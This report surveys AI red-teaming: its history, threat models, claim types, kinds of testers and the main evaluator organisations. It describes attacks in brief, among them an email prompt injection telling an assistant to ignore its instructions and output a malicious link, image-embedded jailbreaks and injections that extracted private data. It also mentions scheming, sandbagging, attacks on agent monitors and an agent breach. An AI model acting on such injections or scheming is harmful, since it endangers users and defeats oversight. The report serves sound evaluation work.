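# Red-teaming AI systems: who does it, what it can establish, and what shared infrastructure would improve it

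## What red-teaming means and where the practice came from

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it in a structured way to find harmful behaviour or ways around its protections before someone malicious does. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, members of the public or other AI models. In a typical exercise, the organisers tell the testers what the system must not do, and the testers try one approach after another until the system does it or time runs out.

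The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* defines the practice more broadly, as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It acknowledges at the start of the paper that the field has no clear answer to which activities the term covers.

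### The thing under attack

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's account of its own testing, describes an assistant that summarises a user's email, an example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The deployed system is everything the user interacts with: the model, the mailbox it reads, the software that passes messages back and forth, and the filters. A developer saves many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the checkpoint that testers attack in March may behave differently from the one that customers get in May. If the assistant can also work through a task over several steps, such as searching a calendar and then sending replies, it is an agent. The prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model do this make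 up its harness.

Safeguards are protections against harmful use. They include training the model to refuse, input and output filters, monitoring, and account controls. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single attack pattern that works across many harmful requests.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. In Microsoft's example, a scammer sends an email with hidden text instructing the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The assistant reads email as part of its job and cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from the data it is processing, so it gives the user the link, which the user may click.

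When testers want to see what a model could do if it never refused, the developer may supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones.

### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures that preceded the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, the US Army began to teach red-teaming at Fort Leavenworth as a general discipline of challenging assumptions, which officers could apply to a plan without playing the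 enemy.

The idea entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, mainly to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models.

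Two papers from 2022 extended the practice to large language models. One of them, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), starts from the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users goaded it into sending racist tweets. Because human testers are expensive and overlook things, the DeepMind team had one language model write test questions for the target chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. In the first batch of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. (The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the study mistakenly gives the size of the batch, about 500,000, as the number of questions that elicited offensive responses.) *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still lists the same three parts, an attack model, a target and a judge, as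 the usual components of automated red-teaming.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant, try to make it "behave badly", and rate their own success from 0 to 4. At each turn, the workers picked the worse of two replies, and the team used these choices in place of a definition of "harmful". The team published all 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people. The paper ends by calling for shared norms and technical standards.

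The figures in both papers describe chatbots several generations old, so nobody should use them to estimate how well a 2026 model would withstand red-teaming.

Developers soon brought in specialists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4 from August 2022, and Microsoft had more than 50 of its own experts test Bing Chat in weekly sprints. Members of the public took part in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers. They chose challenges from a board like a quiz show's. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to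 show bias against a group earned 50. Before the organisers had finished analysing the results, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House, in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the event had demonstrated the value of outside red-teaming.

After that, red-teaming became routine. Anthropic tested the Claude 3 models for image and text risks before deploying them in 2024, and OpenAI ran an external campaign on its o1 models the same year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, lists jailbreaks and prompt injection in its table of contents, alongside vision and health.

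### What people disagree about

Red-teaming has become routine, but people still disagree about what it involves. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. The participants acknowledged that red-teaming had no established best practices. Most thought that it involves adversarial methods, but some red-teamers and researchers dispute even this, arguing that the term now covers safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker.

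In company practice, red-teaming doesn't always involve simulating an adversary. Microsoft's red team emulates ordinary users who encounter failures by accident as well as scammers who cause them deliberately. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines the activity as a structured search, by people or models, for risks that a new system might pose, which doesn't require an adversary. In interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while another practitioner compared the job to content moderation.

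The term stayed vague when governments adopted it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that some uses of the term verged on "security theater". They pointed out that the order's definition left much open, including who besides the developers should take part, with what resources, and who should hear about the results.

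*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that the term "AI red teaming" is too broad, because it now covers so many techniques that the automated ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary benchmarking. Majumdar and colleagues consider the practice too narrow. They want red-teaming to begin before anyone builds anything, with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired.

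Both complaints may be right. The term "red-teaming" covers many techniques, and testers apply most of them to the model and few to the product or the organisation around it.

The varied uses of the term make results hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) notes that developers may use different techniques on the same threat, or the same technique in different ways, which makes it hard to compare the safety of two systems. "We red-teamed it" tells readers little unless the developer also says who attacked what, and how. The adversarial sense of the word is the one worth keeping, because without an attacker, red-teaming hardly differs from testing in general.

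### Neighbouring kinds of test

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed inputs, such as a thousand harmful requests, and counts the refusals. Red-teamers change their inputs as they go, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of.

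A capability evaluation measures whether a system can do something at all, without anyone attacking it. For example, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates how long a task (in human working time) an AI agent can complete at a given reliability. Capability evaluations get confused with red-teaming because evaluators of dangerous skills often want the safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking exercises on OpenAI's models with the cyber-misuse classifiers off, to measure underlying ability. The role of refusals helps distinguish the two. A test of safeguards measures whether the model refuses, whereas OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the things that can distort a capability score, since a model that declines a task has not shown that it would fail at it.

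Expert probing relies on a specialist to judge the answers. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model to assess whether it could help someone cause biological harm. The exercise was also red-teaming, because Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak the model. But Anthropic needed the experts to tell whether an answer was accurate and useful, which a skilled jailbreaker who doesn't know biology cannot do.

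Even if a model's answer is accurate, people may not be able to act on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and for rarely reporting a baseline of what motivated people could do with a web search. A human uplift study supplies that baseline. For example, researchers might give half of a group of novices a model and the other half only a search engine, then compare how far they get on the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task.

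The other related practices come from security and accounting. In a bug bounty, a developer makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, such as a universal jailbreak. In a penetration test, security professionals try to break into a given computer system, such as the server that stores the email assistant's messages, whereas a red team, as Feffer and colleagues describe it, starts by modelling a particular adversary. An audit compares conduct with a standard, for example by checking whether a developer ran the tests its own policy promised. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that people may share less about possible weaknesses if red-teaming is treated as an audit.

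### How far it is a branch of cyber red-teaming

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of what security teams have done for decades, and that the two communities should merge. A chatbot or an agent consists of one or more models inside layers of ordinary software, and their main premise is that an attacker will target the weakest part, whether or not it counts as AI.

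In one Microsoft operation, for example, testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the system's internal functions. They used another injection to make it write a script that ran those functions, then executed the script to extract private user data. A team that looked only at the model, or only at the code, would probably have missed this attack.

Sinha and colleagues also point to a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers recorded scanning, vulnerability analysis, or the preliminary stage in which a team and its host agree on terms. Published papers are a poor sample of what working teams do, and Microsoft's team does both kinds of work, so the counts are better evidence that the two literatures are separate than that the two professions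 are. Still, cyber red-teaming has written rules of engagement that settle scope and legal cover in advance, models of specific attackers, procedures for disclosing flaws, and mature shared tools, all of which AI testers need. It has also expanded to cover new technology before, including cloud services and internet-connected devices.

Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from software. They want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI flaws, and they fear that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers ignore the boundary even if it is real. The case for a merger is strongest for systems such as the email assistant, which have attackers and something to steal or hijack. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager who never meant to attack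 anything, because Sinha and colleagues call the emulation of adversaries the defining feature of red-teaming, and this case has no adversary. They do recommend consulting psychologists about such harms, but that expertise comes from outside the cyber tradition.

AI changes red-teaming because a language model usually samples its replies, while much conventional software does the same thing every time it gets the same input. A model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so a single refusal is weak evidence that an attack does not work. Ganguli and colleagues took advantage of this variation by showing their crowdworkers two replies per turn, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad one.

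Failure is also harder to recognise. A cyber red team knows when it has entered a server it had no permission to enter. CSET listed what it means to "break" a model among the open questions from its workshop, and the answer depends on context. A description of a poison may be fine in a toxicology course but unacceptable in reply to someone who has just named a victim. Whoever commissions the test has to decide beforehand which outputs count as failures.

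A programmer can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for more than a decade, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress in making models robust to them. Security engineers have faced similar problems before. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks the exploits it knows about, adds layers of defence and tries to make attacks harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They would treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as one instance of it, so that a developer who blocks a particular jailbreak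 does not assume the whole class is fixed. They also advise designers to build systems whose security does not depend on the model being secure.

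## Deciding what to test, against which attacker

Suppose a developer claims that a skilled attacker with 40 hours cannot get sustained help with cyber misuse from its AI assistant. Much of the work of testing this claim comes before anyone types a prompt. Someone has to decide what "skilled" means, which version of the assistant the attacker faces, how much help counts as "sustained", and whether the 40 hours include time when the attacker's account is suspended.

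Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm and work backwards to how an attacker could cause it. They find that this produces more useful results than starting from a list of attack techniques. It also saves testers from trying attacks that are unlikely to work. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, so hiding malicious instructions in base64 would probably waste a tester's time. Risk also depends on what people use the model for. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories.

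Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) begins its five-step process for evaluating safeguards by having the developer state what requirements the safeguards should satisfy. Without that statement, nobody can tell whether a successful attack is one the safeguards were supposed to stop.

### Three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations test into three kinds and argues that each needs a different setup.

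A capability claim is about a system's strongest credible performance, so evaluators should supply the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. If the model fails because the harness dropped information about the task, the result doesn't show what the model can do. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

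A comparison claim holds that one system outperforms another. To test it, evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both systems, and use either one shared harness or a small standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR does this for its estimates of task length. When it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. However, a standard harness may understate what each system could do with a tailored one.

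A safeguard claim states that a system's protections withstand a certain kind of attack. To test this claim, testers need the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could mount on a defined budget, including any software the adversary would write. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that applied one jailbreak across many requests and continued after being blocked. If they had only typed prompts by hand, failing to get past the protections would have supported only the narrower claim that the protections resist simple prompting.

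OpenAI adds that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. That is true, but a company could also use this argument to dismiss an embarrassing jailbreak. The obvious remedy is to set the budget in writing before anyone knows the result.

The 40-hour claim is about safeguards. Testing a helpful-only version of the assistant would show how much it could contribute to a break-in if its safeguards failed, which is worth knowing but wouldn't support or refute the claim. Neither would showing that the assistant refuses more often than a competitor's, since a skilled attacker might get past both in an afternoon. A footnote in OpenAI's scheme also excludes claims about misalignment, such as whether a model tends to misbehave when no one is attacking it.

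### Describing the attacker

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. Sinha and colleagues recommend making it as specific as possible and then sticking to it. They repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often leaves the attacker implicit.

Developers' policies vary in how specifically they describe attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' safety policies, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most specific came from Magic, which considers a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" with little or no explanation,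 and the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. Several of the same policies promise realistic testing, but Zhang points out that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing whose abilities it is supposed to match. Whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred, for example, depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each divided into tiers:

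- technical sophistication with AI, from typing prompts to altering a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and beyond
- prior knowledge of the harmful subject
- organisation, from one person or a small cluster to an institution of a hundred or more
- infrastructure, from public resources to large private facilities
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

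Zhang argues that a shared scheme need not constrain organisations that worry about different attackers, because each can describe its own attacker in the same terms, letting a reader see where two tests differ. The scheme comes from a master's project that drew its tiers largely from research on terrorism and cybersecurity, so the boundaries between tiers deserve less trust than the list of attributes. It is useful as a checklist, because an evaluator who has to fill in six entries will notice any left blank.

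*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for separate red-team specifications for different levels of adversary, from persistent non-state groups to the best-resourced states. A red team imitating a state would receive insider credentials, physical access to buildings and detailed knowledge of the system.

The attacker can also be limited. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to carry out prompt injections. It can alter only one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files, and it gets a limited number of queries to the target model. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to the words it produced. A scammer sending emails would rarely have that much information, but the paper states what the attacker sees, so readers can take that into account.

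### The bare model or the whole product

Testers who attack a model directly may find jailbreaks that the finished product's filters would stop, and may miss flaws in the surrounding software. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could reach the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made file.

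The choice of input matters as well, because a text-only test can miss a larger weakness in how a model handles images. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team wrote the malicious instructions on top of an image.

Microsoft's testers play ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it. In one operation, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who expressed an intent to self-harm.

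Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming an AI system across its whole life, which they divide into seven stages. They call this macro-level red-teaming, and they call testing the model itself micro-level red-teaming. At the macro level, a red team might ask whether users will come to rely on the system too much, or whether its monitors raise so many false alarms that staff overlook a real attack. They want findings at each level to guide work at the other, but acknowledge that developing tools to support their proposal remains a serious technical challenge. No single exercise could cover all seven stages, so in practice the list helps a red team choose what to test and see what that test leaves out.

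The claim being tested should determine the scope of the test. The 40-hour claim concerns the assistant that customers use, so testers should face its filters and account monitoring. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, testers should target the bare model, because attackers could run their own copy without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer could not recall the weights after publishing them.

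### Known risks and unforeseen ones

Targeted red-teaming looks for failures already named, such as help with writing malware, while open-ended red-teaming looks for risks that nobody has listed. OpenAI has used both. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of its DALL-E image generator got around a ban on sexual content with "visual synonyms", requests for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice.

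A targeted test can provide evidence against a specific claim or some support for it. We learn little from an open-ended search that finds nothing, because nobody can list what the testers were looking for. But a targeted test would have found the voice imitation only if someone had already thought of it.

Few developers commit to open-ended searches. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine scored 0% on identifying unknown risks. Amazon, G42 and Nvidia scored at most 10%, a grade that means the policy barely acknowledges the idea. Only Amazon scored above zero on open-ended red-teaming by third parties, also at 10%.

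These grades measure written promises rather than practice. OpenAI scored 0%, although Ahmad and colleagues describe campaigns in which it let outside testers explore freely. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy also included a workstream for identifying new categories of risk. The grades predate Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026. Still, a company can quietly drop a practice it never promised to continue. Anyone commissioning a test should therefore ask whether an open-ended search has taken place and, if not, reserve some hours for one.

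Open-ended testing makes sense as the first step because its discoveries can become targets for later tests. GPT-4's testers found that the model could encode and decode text in forms such as base64. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encrypt a message and another could read it.

### How OpenAI sets up an external campaign

In the first of the four steps that Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI chooses testers according to its open questions about the system and the threat models it wants them to consider. Ideally, each area of testing has a starting hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Staff draw up the first list of areas because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers then narrow or broaden it. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while misinformation and bias in images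 mattered more for DALL-E 3.

The next decision is which version the testers get. A version without safeguards shows the underlying risks and suits an open-ended search, but the findings may be obsolete by the time the product ships. A version with safeguards shows what gaps remain.

OpenAI then prepares the interfaces, instructions and documentation. Testers who want to run scripts need an API, which lets programs send requests to the model. The consumer product better reflects what real users will encounter, and a specialised feedback platform can show several replies side by side. The instructions may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards and the priority risks. In exploratory work OpenAI often lets testers choose their own approach, but in a more structured campaign it may prescribe the topics and threat models. Testers usually record the prompt, the reply,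 the category of harm, and a severity rating with the reason for it. Conversations in which the model calls other tools need a fuller record.

Finally, OpenAI sorts the findings and turns some of them into repeatable tests. It checks whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, decides whether to write one. Defining failure after seeing the results works for exploration, but a test meant to confirm or refute a claim needs the definition beforehand, because otherwise the developer can choose one that suits it.

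### A written plan for the 40-hour claim

The table sets a vague version of the invented claim beside a plan that testers could carry out.

| Decision | Vague version | Written plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Our assistant is robust against cyber misuse" | With its safeguards active, the assistant gives no sustained help with cyber misuse to a skilled attacker who spends 40 hours on it |
| System | "Our latest model" | The product that paying customers use, in the version of 1 March, with web browsing, code execution, filters and account monitoring; the developer changes nothing until testing ends |
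| Attacker | "Outside experts" | One person working alone, with five years of professional penetration testing, experience of jailbreaking and no inside knowledge |
| Access and budget | Not stated | 40 working hours within one week, up to five ordinary accounts and $2,000; the attacker may build a harness and use other public models |
| Failure | "Harmful output" | A single method gets correct, usable help on at least six of ten prepared tasks, all involving a break-in to a practice network, and works again when repeated |
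| Stopping | "After extensive testing" | Ten testers work separately; each stops after 40 hours, after a confirmed failure, or when the developer has suspended all five accounts |

In Zhang's terms, this attacker has advanced technical skills and strong knowledge of the subject but little money, no organisation and only public resources. The plan doesn't cover a criminal gang with six months to work on an attack, and the developer shouldn't cite it as if it did.

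Several details in the plan prevent later arguments. A method must work on six of the ten tasks to refute the claim, so that one lucky answer isn't mistaken for sustained help. A method that works on three still goes into the report. The developer doesn't see the tasks beforehand, because it could tune its filters to block them. If a tester leaves a script running overnight, its cost comes out of the $2,000 but the hours don't count towards the 40. Account suspensions count in the developer's favour, since monitoring is one of the safeguards under test. Zhang compares this kind of advance commitment to the pre-analysis plans that medical researchers and economists write before a trial, which make it harder to report only the convenient results.

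With the vague version, either side can explain away any result. If the testers break the assistant, the developer can reply that they had unrealistic access, attacked an old release, or got only output that was already in a textbook. If the testers find nothing, a sceptic can reply that they knew little about hacking or gave up after two days.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a result's value as the factor by which it can shift a belief, which depends on how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a hurried test would find nothing 95% of the time against strong safeguards and 90% of the time against weak ones, a clean result favours strong safeguards by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who began at 50% confidence that the safeguards were strong should move to 51%. If a more demanding test would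 find nothing 90% of the time against strong safeguards but only 10% of the time against weak ones, the factor is nine, and the same reader should move to 90%. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. But a reader who knows only that "outside experts" carried out "extensive testing" cannot tell which of the two tests was run.

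## Choosing who does the testing

The written plan for the 40-hour claim requires ten people who each have five years' experience as penetration testers and also know how to jailbreak a model. The developer may employ a few such people. It could also pay a specialist firm, ask a government institute for help, offer a bounty or approach a university. The choice affects what the test finds and how much weight an outsider should give to a test that finds nothing.

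### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Knows most about | Incentives | Cost to the developer | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The system's design, its early versions and its past failures | Preventing an embarrassing failure, but also helping the employer release on time | Salaries | Harms that nobody at the company has thought of |
| Specialist external organisation | One class of risk, and how tests for it go wrong | A reputation for accuracy, but also the next contract or the next grant of access | Fees or free use of models, staff time, and more people who hold secrets | Risks outside its speciality, and whatever the developer doesn't show it |
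| Government institute | Threats to national security, sometimes from classified information | Public safety, as the government of the day understands it | Staff time and secure access | Harms that rank low among the government's priorities |
| Paid crowd or bounty hunters | Tricks that work, and how people outside the industry use the product | Prizes, which favour attacks that pay quickly | Low per person; a bounty pays only for success | Slow or expensive attacks, and failures that no prize covers |
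| Independent academics | Neglected subjects, languages and regions | Publishing something new | Little, unless the developer funds them | Flaws in unreleased systems, and anything that takes a great deal of computing to find |

An in-house team can start months before release and talk directly to the engineers who will fix what it finds. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats criticisms that in-house testers aren't blinded well enough, that they prefer the developer's categories of harm to the ones users would name, and that they are too much alike. Microsoft answers some of these criticisms by keeping its AI red team separate from the people who build its products, and by adding a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national-security specialist to the team. Kennedy and colleagues also observe that most people who can do expert red-teaming at scale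 already work for AI labs. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model may therefore have no red team and just trust that the model is safe.

Bounties have a different problem, which is that most people who try and fail will never tell the developer. If 500 people each spend a day trying to win a bounty and nobody claims it, the developer can't distinguish that from a week in which nobody tried. So a bounty would be a poor test of the 40-hour claim unless the developer logged every attempt and the time it took. But it's a good way to find a universal jailbreak that the in-house team has overlooked, because only one outsider has to find it.

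Academics choose their own questions, so they are more likely to investigate problems that no customer or regulator has asked about. They can usually test only released products, and if they do so uninvited, they may lose their accounts or be sued.

### The main organisations

A few organisations do most of the outside testing that developers cite. One is METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. It now describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents its pilot assessment of the agents that four participating developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally.

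METR also does adversarial red-teaming. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.

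Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. In September 2026 it reported taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, which works inside a developer. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase of embedded work with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining their behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but points out that the arrangement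 falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Other groups concentrate on particular dangers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers use to measure a model's knowledge of laboratory virology. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills. Gray Swan runs public contests that pay people for breaking models, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacks developers' safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio, METR and the large consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators. Accenture's presence suggests that the work is starting to attract companies that already audit and advise big business.

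The UK and US governments have their own institutes. UK AISI, which built the automated attack on GPT-5.5, tests models and publishes methods for testing safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a partnership in which Microsoft and NIST develop methods for adversarial assessment together, including shared datasets and workflows. The partnership gives NIST knowledge that it would struggle to build up alone, but it also lets a company whose products NIST may test help decide how such tests work.

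### What a developer can ask outsiders to do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to the model and reaches its own conclusion. For GPT-5, such teams examined long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and, where needed, versions with fewer safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. An outside team that chooses its own tests can surprise the developer more than either of the other two forms allows.

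In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and asks outsiders to check its methods. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone would then be able to retrain the models, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It retrained them itself to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, a process called adversarial fine-tuning. It then tested whether they reached "High" capability, a danger threshold in its safety policy.

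Few organisations outside the major labs have the computing power and staff to repeat this. OpenAI therefore spent several weeks showing its methods and raw results to outside assessors, including METR, and collecting their recommendations. Some changed the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

The best feature of this arrangement is that OpenAI publishes the advice it rejected, so readers can judge whether it dismissed anything important. But reviewers can criticise only what the developer shows them. If OpenAI's engineers had missed a better way of retraining the model, the reviewers might have suspected it but couldn't have shown it. OpenAI hopes to use the same approach wherever it isn't practical for outsiders to run an evaluation themselves. That is sensible when the alternative is no outside check, but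 it would be less welcome if used instead of giving a well-equipped government institute the means to run the experiment.

For expert probing, OpenAI invited biologists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The biologists scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red-teaming, a term it uses for stress-testing particular safeguards. Experts can tell whether a protocol would work, but they are less reliable at judging how a beginner would cope with it, because they have to imagine not knowing what they know. A human uplift study with real beginners would be better evidence of how beginners would do.

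The developer needs independent evaluation to test the claim that the assistant withstands 40 hours of attack. A reviewer could help by reading the plan first and objecting to the ten practice tasks, but that wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

### Two attempts to widen the pool

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the most serious failures turn up only when a tester has deep knowledge of a subject, language or region, and that no single company can employ everyone with that knowledge.

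The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents. Some study how attackers can manipulate models, and others study how models can help defenders. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't demand particular results. The Alignment Research Group at New York University received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), as did Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026). If all 18 labs got that much, the total would be $450,000. A gift of $25,000 would pay for part of a researcher's year or a good deal of model use, but it's unlikely to let a university lab compete with a developer's own team.

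The second part, which bears more directly on red-teaming, is a network of specialists who join Microsoft's red-teamers on subjects, languages or types of attack that the staff don't cover. It adds more knowledge than independence, since the specialists work as an extension of the company's own team. Microsoft's announcement sets out aims but no findings, so it's too early to say whether the alliance catches anything Microsoft would have missed.

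Kennedy and colleagues wanted to recruit testers from a whole country. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran an online exercise with a NIST pilot programme. Any adult US resident could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers specifically invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers.

The exercise was a capture-the-flag contest, a format from computer security in which players score by achieving set objectives. Participants attacked three language models in three scenarios that NIST had defined. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Spoilers are harmless, so they are convenient to forbid in a public contest, and the skill of getting around that rule may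 carry over to rules that matter more.

The organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for a second round, held in person that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. Four owners of AI models had applied to have their systems attacked, and each system was some kind of office software. The red-teamers, in two groups, tried to produce failures in six categories from NIST's list of generative-AI risks. They also had to judge whether the list was useful for red-teaming. In Singapore, Humane Intelligence and the government's media regulator ran a third exercise, on bias across nine countries and languages, which produced data for new benchmarks.

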